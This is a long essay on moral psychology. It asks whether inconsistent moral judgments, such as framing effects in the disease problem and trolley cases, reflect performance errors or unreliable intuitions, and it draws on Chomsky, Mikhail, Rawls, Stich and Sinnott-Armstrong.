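# Moral competence and performance error in the interpretation of inconsistent moral judgments

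## Competence, performance and inconsistent moral judgments

People sometimes give different moral verdicts on the same act depending on how the case is worded, which cases they saw before it, or simply when they are asked. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what these changes reveal. Some borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and argue that each person has stable moral knowledge, and that the inconsistencies are errors in using it.

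In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programs described differently. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, even though A and C are the same program, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 survive. B and D are also the same. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

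No student in this experiment contradicted themselves, because each saw only one wording. But if the two groups were alike, the percentages limit how many people would have done so after seeing both. Out of every 100 people, 72 would take the certain option under the first wording and at most 22 of those would still take it under the second, so at least 50 would switch. As many as 94 would switch if everyone who took the certain option under the second wording had gambled under the first. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly complain that all earlier experiments on how wording and presentation affect moral judgments had compared separate groups, which does not allow an accurate estimate of how much any one person's judgments change. They tested the same people more than once.

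### Competence and performance

Chomsky drew the distinction between linguistic competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language. Performance is the use of that knowledge in concrete situations, which memory, distraction, shifts of attention and mistakes also affect.

One sentence is enough to see the two come apart. Start with "The nurse went home." English allows a relative clause after a noun, so "The nurse who the patient thanked went home" is also a sentence. The same rule applies to "the patient", and using it once more gives:

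> The nurse who the patient who the doctor treated thanked went home.

Most readers get lost in the sentence "The nurse the patient the doctor treated thanked went home." But it uses no rule that "The nurse the patient thanked went home" does not, and a reader with a pencil can work out that the doctor treated the patient, the patient thanked the nurse, and the nurse went home. Chomsky says that a sentence with the same structure is grammatical but low in "acceptability", his term for how natural a sentence is and how easily people understand it on first hearing. The reader has to remember three nouns before reaching the first verb, and memory is limited. A linguist could not solve the problem by adding a rule against such sentences, because the difficulty comes from the way the rules combine and not from any one of them.

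This diagnosis is believable because memory limits also show up in tasks that have nothing to do with grammar, and because the difficulty goes away once the reader can use pencil and paper. A linguist who calls the failure a performance error therefore has reasons to do so other than wanting to keep the rule. Anyone who says the same about a moral judgment needs similar reasons.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, applies the distinction to morality by asking three questions that Chomsky asked about language: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. A theory of moral competence answers the first question by describing the largely unconscious system of moral knowledge that a person is supposed to draw on when judging acts. A theory of moral performance answers the third by describing how people use that knowledge on a particular occasion, which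 also depends on factors such as memory, attention, mood and wording. The second question involves childhood development and innateness, and is mostly not needed to address the dispute over inconsistent judgments.

A performance error is a judgment that departs from what the person's competence implies because some other factor interfered. Suppose a woman's competence implies that it is wrong to break a serious promise for a trivial reason. When tired, she skims a description of someone doing that, misses the word "trivial", and answers that it was fine. She misjudges the case because she read it carelessly, though her moral knowledge is intact.

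Mikhail argues that people have a system of moral knowledge because they readily judge acts they have never come across before, and do so in fairly predictable ways. Nobody's experience could supply a verdict on every new act, he reasons, so people must be applying principles, whether or not they know it. The parallel with language is looser than this argument implies. The rules of grammar generate sentences, whereas moral principles sort acts that the mind can already represent. Mikhail has allowed that language may be an infinite combinatorial system in a way that morality is not. We can still speak of performance errors, though, since this requires only that a person has some body of moral knowledge distinct from its use on a given occasion.

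### Operative and express principles

Speakers follow rules that they cannot state. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) illustrate this with Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a meaningless but grammatical sentence that nobody had produced before. Most people cannot explain what makes it grammatical, and the rules they remember from school rarely help. The principles that account for people's judgments are called operative principles, and those that people can put into words are called express principles.

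Two cases from moral philosophy illustrate the same gap in ethics. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, and the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a large man. The bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing the man into its path, which will kill him.

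Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the large man, and many of them struggle to name a principle that covers both answers. One candidate for the operative principle is that a person may not harm someone as a means of saving others, though they may sometimes cause the same harm as a side effect. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas throwing the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty. A respondent who rejects the push might still explain that the right act is always the one that saves the most lives. This express principle contradicts the respondent's own verdict.

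The two trolley verdicts are consistent if the difference between killing as a means and killing as a side effect matters morally. A strict consequentialist, who counts only outcomes, sees both cases as trading one life for five and concludes that one of the verdicts is wrong. So whether the verdicts are inconsistent depends on which features of a case a person takes to matter.

### Considered judgments

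A theorist who wants to infer someone's moral competence from their judgments has to decide which judgments to trust. The philosopher John Rawls proposed relying on considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour the exercise of their sense of justice. When making such a judgment, the person is confident and does not hesitate. They are not upset or frightened, and do not stand to gain from either answer. They also have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. The usual excuses for a mistake are missing, so the judgment is more likely to reflect the person's moral capacity without distortion.

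Rawls's earlier list, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), was a good deal stricter. There a judgment counts as considered only if:

- the judge is safe from any foreseeable consequences of giving it;
- the judge does not stand to gain from it personally;
- the case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not especially difficult;
- the judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side;
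- the judge feels certain of it;
- competent judges (Rawls meant intelligent, informed, reasonable and sympathetic people) give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places;
- the judge does not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles, since a principle gets no honest test from verdicts that people reached by applying it.

The 1951 list would exclude most of the judgments psychologists have collected. The disease problem and the trolley cases are hypothetical, so no answer to them qualifies, however calm the respondent. The stability requirement also excludes any type of case on which competent judges give different answers at different times. Unstable judgments therefore never enter the data, so the theorist does not have to correct them as mistakes.

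The later and looser definition has the opposite problem. Tversky and Kahneman's students were filling in a short questionnaire in a classroom. They had nothing to gain or fear, and plenty of them were presumably confident. Many answers to both wordings would therefore count as considered judgments, so requiring calm and disinterest does not screen out the effect of wording. Rawls expected some irregularities to remain even in considered judgments, and thought that people might revise them on meeting principles that made sense of the rest. The definition may also exclude judgments that it should keep. Edward (2022) argues against ignoring judgments that people make in anxious states. This objection is plausible, because fear for another person's safety can distort a judgment, but it can also make someone notice the danger.

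### Kinds of inconsistency

A *framing effect* is a change of judgment that comes from how a case is presented and not from any morally relevant feature of it. In the disease problem, the standard example, the programs, the probabilities and the number of deaths stay fixed, and only the description changes. However, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online survey of this research, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant already takes a position in moral theory. The survey adds that some factors look irrelevant on a very wide range of theories, and the choice between "saved" and "die" to describe the same 600 people is about as safe an example as there is. The difference between the switch and footbridge cases is a less safe example, because a consequentialist could call it mere presentation and most other people would not.

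An *order effect* is a framing effect in which the judgment of a case depends on which cases came before it. For example, someone might approve of throwing the switch when that case comes first but condemn it after reading about the man on the footbridge, even though the switch case is the same both times.

*Retest instability* is a change of verdict when the same person judges the same case, described in the same words, at a later time. For example, a man says on Monday that it is wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, and a week later says that it is permissible. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for such changes by asking participants to judge the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas (cases like the trolley ones, where harming someone saves others) three times, six to eight days apart. A change on retest has more possible explanations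 than a framing effect does. The man may have answered carelessly on one of the two days, or he may never have had a settled view. He may also have changed his mind for a good reason during the week, in which case neither answer is a performance error.

The remaining two terms describe the pattern in a set of judgments, whatever the source of the variation. *Noise* is variation with no consistent direction. If a woman rates the wrongness of the push from 1 to 7 on four successive Mondays and gives 6, 4, 5 and 6 for no identifiable reason, the variation is noise. *Bias* is a shift in a consistent direction, as when respondents reliably rate the push a point less wrong just after reading the switch case. Chomsky had a similar contrast in mind when he described speakers' errors as "random or characteristic".

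Averaging reduces noise but not bias. The typical error in the mean of *n* independent ratings shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the mean of a hundred ratings is ten times as precise as a single rating. Had Tversky and Kahneman given each wording to 15,000 people, they would have estimated the percentages choosing the certain option much more precisely, but the gap between the two wordings would have remained. A performance error can be noise or bias, so a theorist who treats all inconsistency as noise will miss the biases.

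### Which judgment is the error?

Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to visual perspective. As a traveller follows a winding mountain road, first one peak looks higher and then another. The traveller concludes that some of these impressions are wrong, even without knowing which. A surveyor could determine which peak is higher. Tversky and Kahneman point out that decisions have no such objective standard, which is why the effect of framing troubled them.

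Sometimes inconsistent choices do seem to be mistakes. In another of their experiments, 150 respondents faced a pair of choices about money, and 73% picked a combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When a new group of 86 saw the two combinations already added up, all of them took the better one. The original choices left people worse off by their own measure.

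Neither option in the disease problem beats the other in the way that $250 beats $240, because the certain program and the gamble save the same number of people on average. The word "saved" may make people too cautious, the word "die" may make them too reckless, or both wordings may pull people away from what they would otherwise think. Tversky and Kahneman concede that in this case "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned". A defender of moral competence has to go further and hold that one of the two answers expresses what the person really knows about morality while the other departs from it. That defender therefore needs a justification for calling one of two conflicting judgments an error.

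## Inconsistency as performance error

The writers who have tried hardest to justify calling some moral judgments errors take the comparison with grammar literally. As Martin (2012) explains in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Mikhail calls the system of moral knowledge that he attributes to every normal adult "moral grammar". Hauser and colleagues likewise hold that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. These writers mainly want to know what the system contains, and inconsistent answers make that harder to find out. But their reasons for disregarding such answers together support the view that people's moral knowledge is stable and that the inconsistency arises when people apply that knowledge.

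### The argument from idealisation

The case has four steps:

1. To study any mental capacity, a scientist has to describe how it works when nothing disturbs it.
2. What a person says or does on a given occasion always has several causes, and the capacity is only one of them.
3. Considered judgments, which people make calmly and with nothing to gain, leave out the disturbances we already know about.
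4. The judgments that remain are too regular, and too hard for the people who make them to explain, to come from anything but a system of principles.

If all of this is right, when someone gives two conflicting verdicts on the same act, the system probably supports only one of them and something interfered with the other.

The legal philosopher Matthias Mahlmann, in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, defends the idealisation with everyday comparisons. Alcohol blurs vision, but nobody would describe human vision as a system for producing blurred images. Loud techno music affects how well people solve mathematical problems, but nobody thinks a theory of how humans do mathematics should mention it. Hauser and colleagues add that a grammar does not mention whether the speaker has just quarrelled with a lover or is addressing a stadium. Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010), in *The Linguistic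 Analogy*, give the distinction between competence and performance as one of their main reasons for modelling the study of moral judgment on linguistics.

A person's answer to a moral question depends on their moral competence and on other factors, such as mood, memory and the wording of the question. If a woman judges the same case differently on Monday and Thursday, her competence or one of the other factors has changed. People rarely gain or lose moral knowledge in three days without noticing, so the change was probably in one of the other factors.

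This is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that either answer was an error. The competence *C* may contain no verdict on the case, so that *F* settles the answer both times and neither answer departs from *C*. A defender of the performance-error interpretation therefore has to show that *C* does imply a verdict. That argument depends on the claim that considered judgments are regular enough to need a system of principles.

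To filter out known distortions, Mikhail borrows Rawls's strict early criteria and counts only judgments that are stable, impartial, calm and confident as data. Mahlmann recommends asking about idealised and often artificial cases with as little political and cultural charge as possible, and calls studying the moral faculty through opinions on abortion a "methodological nonstarter". This is a sensible way to keep party loyalty out of the answers. However, Rawls preferred ordinary cases, and people may be least sure of their judgments about the cases theorists invent to avoid politics.

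### A grammar for trolley cases

The evidence for a system of principles comes largely from trolley cases. Nearly 90% of the people Mikhail and colleagues asked said a bystander may throw the switch, and nearly 90% said he may not push the large man. Mahlmann cites a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, who found the same contrast among 70,000 participants in 42 countries and attributed it more to basic cognitive processes than to cultural norms.

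Mikhail explains the contrast by supposing that the mind converts a story into a structured description before it applies any moral rule. The mind first works out the order of events, and then what caused what. It marks harms as bad effects, and benefits and prevented harms as good ones. Then it sorts these effects into ends, means and side effects.

In the footbridge case, the description that results is of a bystander who harms a man's body as a means of stopping the trolley. A rule against intentional battery, which is harmful contact without consent, forbids this. In the switch case the death is a side effect, and the principle of double effect applies. According to this principle, an act that a rule normally prohibits is permissible if four conditions hold:

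- the agent does not directly intend the prohibited act as such;
- the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones;
- the good effects outweigh the bad;
- the agent has no morally preferable alternative.

Respondents do not recite any of this to themselves. Hauser and colleagues compare their knowledge to that of a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball without calculating its path.

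The answers are so lopsided, and so few people can explain them, that principles of some kind do seem necessary to account for them. A second pair of cases gives much weaker support. In one, Ned can divert the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one. Doing so will kill a man on the loop, whose body will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. In the other, Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object on the loop will slow the trolley, and the man is standing in front of it. Mikhail's rules forbid Ned from diverting the trolley because he would be using the man as a means, but permit Oscar to do so because the man's death would be a side effect.

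About 48% of respondents nevertheless said that Ned may divert the trolley, and 38% said that Oscar may not. If everyone has the grammar that Mikhail describes, all of these answers are performance errors. If the same percentages held for people who judged both cases, between 48% and 86% of them would make at least one error, depending on how many erred in both. On Ned's case alone, about 52% would have answered correctly, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

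The judgments that differ from Mikhail's verdicts may still have been errors. Linguists call the sentence about the nurse, the patient and the doctor grammatical even though most readers get lost in it, but they can explain what goes wrong. For Ned and Oscar, a defender of the performance-error account could say that the stories differ in one small detail, and that readers who overlook it cannot respond to it. In that case, people who have drawn the track and can say what stops the trolley should mostly arrive at Mikhail's verdicts. If they understood every detail and still split evenly, it would be more natural to conclude that about half of them have different principles, or none that covers the case.

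### Smells and wordings

Mahlmann also complains that many recent studies in moral psychology are presented as studies of moral competence but to a surprisingly large degree examine performance problems. One of his examples is Schnall and colleagues' (2008) work on how smells affect moral judgment. Another is the feeling of being controlled, for which he cites Haley and Fessler's (2005) experiment on how subtle cues affect generosity in an anonymous economic game. He says that researchers who want to study the competence need to factor out such influences, though he admits that this is not easy.

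He has a point. If a bad smell makes people judge an act more harshly, that doesn't settle what they think of the act when the air is clean, and people can agree without a moral theory that the smell has no bearing on whether the act was wrong. The generosity experiment is even less relevant, because it measured what people gave and not what they judged to be right, and Mahlmann himself insists on distinguishing behaviour from the moral evaluation of it.

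But his comparisons make the argument look stronger than it is. Alcohol disturbs vision from outside, whereas many optical illusions occur without any outside interference. A sober person in good light can see two equal lines as unequal, even after measuring them. Vision scientists treat such illusions as evidence of how the visual system works. A theory of competence can ignore framing effects on moral judgment if they are like drunkenness, but not if they are like illusions, because they would then be some of the best evidence about that competence.

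Wording is also harder to factor out than smell, because the moral faculty takes the description of a case as its input. In Mikhail's account, the rules that turn a description into good and bad effects belong to the competence itself. Applied to the disease problem from the previous section, those rules would mark "200 people will be saved" as good, because it describes a prevented harm, and "400 people will die" as bad, because it describes a harm. Someone who always worked out the unstated half of the outcome would end up with the same description from both wordings. If people have rules that require this step and skip it out of haste, they make a performance error. But if the rules apply only to what the story states, the two wordings lead to different descriptions, and a person whose competence is working perfectly will judge them differently. The effect of wording would then be part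 of the competence.

### Cohen's argument about reasoning

Defenders could avoid these difficulties if experiments could not reveal a fault in anyone's competence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that they cannot reveal one in people's competence at reasoning in a 1981 article, "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?".

Psychologists have collected many examples of people reasoning badly. Wason and Johnson-Laird showed people four half-masked cards and asked which masks they had to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct choices are the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows none on the right. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only five of 128 university students chose correctly. Many people who had chosen only the first of these cards stood by their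 answer even after unmasking the other and seeing that it broke the rule. *Reason and Rationality* attributes to researchers on heuristics and biases the widely discussed interpretation that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple shortcuts instead.

Cohen rejected this interpretation. In Stich's reconstruction, his argument is as follows:

1. Norms of reasoning rest on intuitions, which Cohen describes as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so. A theorist of good reasoning looks for the simplest principles that entail most of these intuitions, and tolerates scattered exceptions, as physicists do with the ideal gas laws.
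2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence looks for the simplest principles that account for most of the same intuitions.
3. The theory of good reasoning and the theory of people's competence are therefore identical. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and the norms would have to change to match.
4. So competence cannot fall short of the norms. People do make mistakes, as Cohen happily admitted, but all of them are performance errors.

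The argument applies to ethics with little change. If moral norms rest on considered judgments, and a theory of moral competence systematises the same judgments, then no experiment can show that people's moral competence is mistaken. Framing effects would count as performance errors whatever studies of them found.

### Bad rules that people accept

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, attacked the first premise of this argument a year before Cohen's article. They criticized the philosopher Nelson Goodman's view that rules of inference are justified when they agree with the particular inferences people accept, after some adjustment to both. Rawls later called this method reflective equilibrium. Stich and Nisbett argued that some terrible rules pass this test in practice.

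One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has stayed away. Plenty of gamblers bet on this principle, and it has had educated defenders. Henry Coppée taught it in a logic textbook whose revised edition came out in 1874. Another bad rule concerns evidence that a treatment works. Psychologists gave people figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured |
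|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 |

The recovery rate was 87.5% for both treated and untreated patients, so the treatment did nothing. Many people concluded that it worked, usually because so many treated patients had recovered, and they were willing to endorse the general rule behind this inference. Their rule and their inferences agree, so both are justified on Goodman's account. Stich and Nisbett admit that they rely partly on anecdote and conjecture, especially about whether people would endorse their bad rules when these were spelled out.

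Goodman's supporters might reply that these people have not reflected enough, and that a good teacher could correct them. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often works. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy how past throws of a die could affect the next one, the believers were receptive to the correct view. But they also got a few people to doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin has to produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long run of heads. For moral reasons, they did not go on to convert anyone. Reflection may therefore lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on who guides it. This should worry anyone who hopes to find a person's underlying moral verdict by having them think harder, since moral arguments are at least as easy to make persuasive as bad arguments about coins.

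In the 1985 paper, Stich used the comparison with grammar against Cohen. Linguists expect French and Korean speakers to have different linguistic competences, so Stich asked why everyone should have the same competence in reasoning. The only answer he found in Cohen's work was a brief suggestion that the competence might be innate. If people's competences differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms, and Cohen has to say which is correct. If he says that each person's competence is right for that person, a stupid inference becomes acceptable as long as it follows the reasoner's own rules. He could side with the majority, but the majority can be wrong.

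Under a majority standard, some mistakes would be correct, such as ignoring regression to the mean. Children whose parents are both in the 95th percentile for height will on average be below it, but most people expect them to match their parents. Stich later argued more generally, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, that reflective equilibrium cannot choose between different ways of thinking. Linguists do not face this problem because they do not claim that French is the right language and Korean the wrong one.

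Stich's alternative is to judge people's reasoning by the reflective judgments of experts, such as statisticians. But he and Nisbett had already noticed that if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", anyone who said the experts were wrong about a rule would be contradicting themselves, which they plainly are not. They concluded that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of the people the speaker thinks should count, and that some disputes about who should count have no rational resolution. That conclusion is bleak for ethics, because people disagree far more about who the moral experts are than about who understands statistics.

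Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, found both the general argument and the version that relies on reflective equilibrium initially appealing, but concluded that neither establishes that humans are rational. His book *Without Good Reason* argues that only empirical work can settle how rational people are. A reviewer for Times Higher Education remarked that much then depends on distinguishing a mind that has a rational programme but suffers odd disturbances from one that never had the programme.

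These replies defeat Cohen's guarantee, but he is still right that an experimenter who says people judge badly needs a standard of good judgment. For reasoning, that standard could come from something other than intuitions. *Cognitive Success*, by Schurz and Hertwig, proposes judging cognition by how successful it is, and someone who pays for the worthless treatment loses money without getting healthier, whatever their intuitions. Moral judgments have no measure of success that is similarly independent of people's intuitions, so the premise that norms rest on intuitions is more plausible about ethics than about probability.

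The defenders of moral grammar also make a weaker claim than Cohen did. Mikhail claims that people have a system of moral principles but leaves open whether those principles are correct, so he could accept all of Stich's examples of bad competence. Variation in competence is a more serious problem for his view. If competence in reasoning can differ between people, so can moral competence, and the respondents who approve of what Ned does may simply have different principles from those who do not.

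### Setting aside contrary intuitions

An obvious objection to moral grammar is that the distinction between competence and performance lets its defenders dismiss any conflicting intuition as a performance error. This objection would matter less if other evidence for the grammar were strong. But Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, see little evidence that moral judgment follows the linguistic model of principles and parameters, in which children are born with fixed principles and a limited set of options that experience selects from. They are open to innate influences on morality, since they think the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared to learn them.

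Defenders have a reasonable answer to the charge. All scientists discard some data, and the rules for discarding moral judgments depend on conditions such as fear, haste and personal gain, not on the verdicts, so a researcher can apply them before knowing what anyone answered. They exclude the judgment of someone who condemns an act while furious with the person who did it, as well as that of someone who approves of it while taking a bribe. This answer easily covers judgments influenced by alcohol or smells.

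Mikhail holds that a theory of moral competence has to come before a theory of moral performance, so he need not provide the second yet. As Martin points out, this commits defenders of the moral grammar to treating some judgments as reflecting competence and rejecting others as performance errors. Without an account of performance, they often have no reason to reject a judgment except that the grammar implies a different one. For example, the respondents who approved of what Ned does were, as far as anyone knows, as calm and disinterested as those who disapproved.

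Martin also lists patterns that look too regular to be slips. Men and women differ in some of their moral judgments, and people favour the young, their own relatives and members of their own group. A defender might say that judgments favouring relatives never counted as data because they break the requirement of impartiality. But many people, and a good number of moral philosophers, think that parents ought to put their own children first, so using impartiality as a filter takes a side in that dispute, even though it looks like a condition on the state of the judge. Martin concludes that either the theory attributes the wrong principles to people, or a moral grammar is the wrong model of how they judge.

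The same move appears in the debate about free will. Compatibilists think that people can be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and incompatibilists deny it. Ordinary people give answers of both kinds, depending on the question. Nichols and Knobe described a "performance error" model, in which people's real theory of responsibility is incompatibilist and their compatibilist answers come from emotional interference. Kimbrough objects to their wording, in which people merely "declare" an agent responsible but "embrace" the theory that the agent is not. A compatibilist could instead treat the emotional answers as the exercise of competence and the abstract theory as a mistake about it, and the answers alone don't show which interpretation is right.

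### What would count against the view

Defenders can answer the charge by making predictions that could fail. The boldest so far comes from Dwyer and colleagues, who predict that people's moral judgments are "largely immune to the effects of context" and say that recent findings support this. The prediction concerns performance, because it is about the judgments people actually give. It therefore succeeds if experimenters find only small effects of wording and order, and fails if they find large ones, even if every one of those is a performance error. The prediction would be untestable if defenders counted small effects as support but dismissed large ones as performance errors.

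Mikhail's position is harder to test in this way because it is compatible with a good deal of inconsistency. But if inconsistent judgments are performance errors, people should become more consistent as the conditions for judging improve, for instance when they are rested, have plenty of time and have checked that they understand the case. They should also converge on a particular answer. In the disease problem, either the people who read "saved" should move towards the answers of those who read "die", or the reverse, and a defender of the position should be able to predict which. If both groups thought carefully and kept their answers, the defender would have to explain what was still interfering with their judgment.

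If inconsistent moral judgments are performance errors, people should usually recognise them as errors. Speakers who hear a recording of their own slips of the tongue can normally tell that they did not mean to say them. Likewise, people who see their two verdicts on the same act side by side should tend to disown one, and different people should tend to disown the same one. It would count against this view if many people stood by both verdicts, as Wason and Johnson-Laird's subjects stood by their choice of cards, or if they chose which one to disown more or less at random.

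A cause that interferes with moral judgment should also have effects outside it. If tiredness makes people miss a morally important word in a story, it should make them miss unimportant words too, and researchers can check this without knowing what anybody's moral competence contains. A large framing effect among people who had read every word, remembered all of it and felt sure of their answer would be a problem for the performance-error explanation, because its defenders would have no lapse to point to.

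## Inconsistency as evidence of unreliability

A critic can use inconsistency as evidence against moral judgments without showing that a lapse caused it. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, uses it this way against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else. An intuitionist might cite the belief that it is wrong to kill an innocent person for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong calls such immediate beliefs moral intuitions, and he argues that people who know about framing effects have a reason to stop accepting their intuitions without confirmation.

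### The premises

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know it, the intuitions are justified only with support from other beliefs.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
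3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are justified only with support from other beliefs.

In this argument, a process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, adds "or at least correct in some broad sense" to accommodate philosophers who doubt that moral judgments can be true.

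The fourth premise limits whom the argument applies to. In a later version, Sinnott-Armstrong restricts the argument to informed adults, and gives children and medieval peasants as examples of the uninformed. The argument concludes only that an informed person needs some further reason to rely on an intuition, not that any particular intuition is false.

### Why it does not matter which judgment is wrong

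People are more likely to approve of turning the trolley when the question describes this as saving the five than when it describes it as killing the one. Most of them see only one wording, so they never contradict themselves outright. Demaree-Cotton explains why their judgments can still be inconsistent. Someone who hears the "kill" version and says that turning the trolley is wrong is committed to saying the same about the "save" version, just as they would be if a Scot read the story aloud, because neither the wording nor the accent affects whether the act is wrong. If they would have approved of the act in the "save" version, the judgment they made and the judgment they would have made cannot both be correct.

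If a bathroom scale shows 70 kilos on tiles and 74 on carpet, its owner can know that at least one reading is wrong without knowing their weight. Similarly, Sinnott-Armstrong has to say only that the two popular answers to the disease problem cannot both be right, whereas a defender of moral competence has to say which one departs from what people really know.

He does need the premise that the frame makes no moral difference, which is a moral claim. McDonald and colleagues therefore rely on factors that both sides agree are irrelevant and leave out frames that convey different information. Demaree-Cotton accepts that wording and order are irrelevant, but does not accept this for the switch from a character called Jim to "you", which some experimenters have also treated as a frame. Respondents know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and some of that knowledge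 could bear on what they ought to do.

The intuitionist can object that believing wording to be morally irrelevant looks like relying on an intuition, so the critic seems to trust at least one kind. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested whether intuitions about which features matter resist framing better than verdicts on acts do. If so, an intuitionist could give up the verdicts and keep the intuitions about relevance. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that he is only using a premise his opponents accept. That is fair, but it means the argument has no force against someone who trusts no moral intuitions. Such a person hardly needs convincing, however.

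### How likely the frame is to decide the verdict

Demaree-Cotton grants the first premise and rejects the second. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. Reliability depends on how often a process goes wrong. She says a frame determines a person's judgment if they would have made an inconsistent one had only the frame been different. Her amended second premise is that moral intuitions are unreliable where frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them. The third premise must then be that frames are this likely to determine them in many circumstances.

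Sinnott-Armstrong declined to give an exact cut-off, but suggested that a belief is unjustified if its holder should put the chance of error as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton objects that he never showed the chance to be anywhere near that high. She estimated from published studies that framing determines about one judgment in five, but McDonald and colleagues reject her method.

Even if that estimate is right, it does not show that moral intuitions are 80% reliable. Suppose that the frame determines the verdicts of 20 people in every 100, and that the two wordings are equally common. Whichever answer is correct, ten of the 20 will see the wording that leads them to the wrong one. The other 80 would answer the same way under both wordings, but that does not show that they are right. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently mistaken. The total number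 of errors could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 90.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong. Framing alone would guarantee an error rate of 45% only if frames determined 90% of verdicts, and even if they determined every verdict, the guaranteed rate would be 50%. He needs other evidence, and he cites some, including the influence of emotion and partiality and the extent of moral disagreement. Disagreement may support his conclusion more strongly than framing does. If the 80 people with stable answers split evenly between yes and no, 40 of them are also wrong, which brings the total to 50. But this assumes that one answer is correct for everybody.

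Demaree-Cotton raises two further worries about her own estimate. First, a single judgment may be exposed to several frames at once. If five independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. Second, "one in five" could mean that framing affects everybody's judgments one-fifth of the time, or that it affects one-fifth of people all of the time. Someone who might be in that fifth has more reason to worry than someone who errs occasionally.

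McDonald and colleagues say that how much error is too much is a normative question. The answer can depend on the stakes, they say, since moral mistakes sometimes break up families and friendships.

### From some intuitions to all of them

Experimenters have mostly tested framing on strange and difficult cases. Sinnott-Armstrong extends their results to moral beliefs in general with an analogy, which Hermann (2017) examines at length in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California is made there. Someone who buys a glass in California and knows nothing else about it should think there is a 60% chance that it is Californian. If they learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, they should lower that estimate. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people should likewise apply the error rate of moral beliefs in general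 to each of their own, until they learn that the belief belongs to a more reliable class.

Hermann's best objection is that we have no equivalent of the 60% for moral beliefs, since researchers have no general statistics on how many of them are true and philosophers do not even agree on which beliefs count as moral.

Hermann also objects to what the analogy implies about obvious cases, such as the belief that it is wrong to torture a child for pleasure. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people do have special information about this belief, for example that it is uncontroversial and stays the same across moods and contexts. Hermann finds it absurd that anyone should need such information. For her, a morally competent agent cannot be mistaken here, and doubting the belief would call the doubter's competence into question. By "moral competence" she means practical skill, not an unconscious system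 of principles. Sinnott-Armstrong's reply is less absurd than she thinks, but it limits what his argument achieves. If everyone already has the support they need in obvious cases, the argument makes a difference only in hard ones. In his later work with Rehren, he claims only that framing effects count against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments".

Demaree-Cotton doubts that such information would even make the justification inferential. Someone who learns that a shop's lamp gives ordinary white light loses a reason to doubt that the apple in front of them is red, but they cannot infer the apple's colour from the lamp. Likewise, learning that framing effects are weak removes a reason to doubt that turning the trolley is wrong, without implying that turning it is wrong.

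### Frames that change only the strength of an intuition

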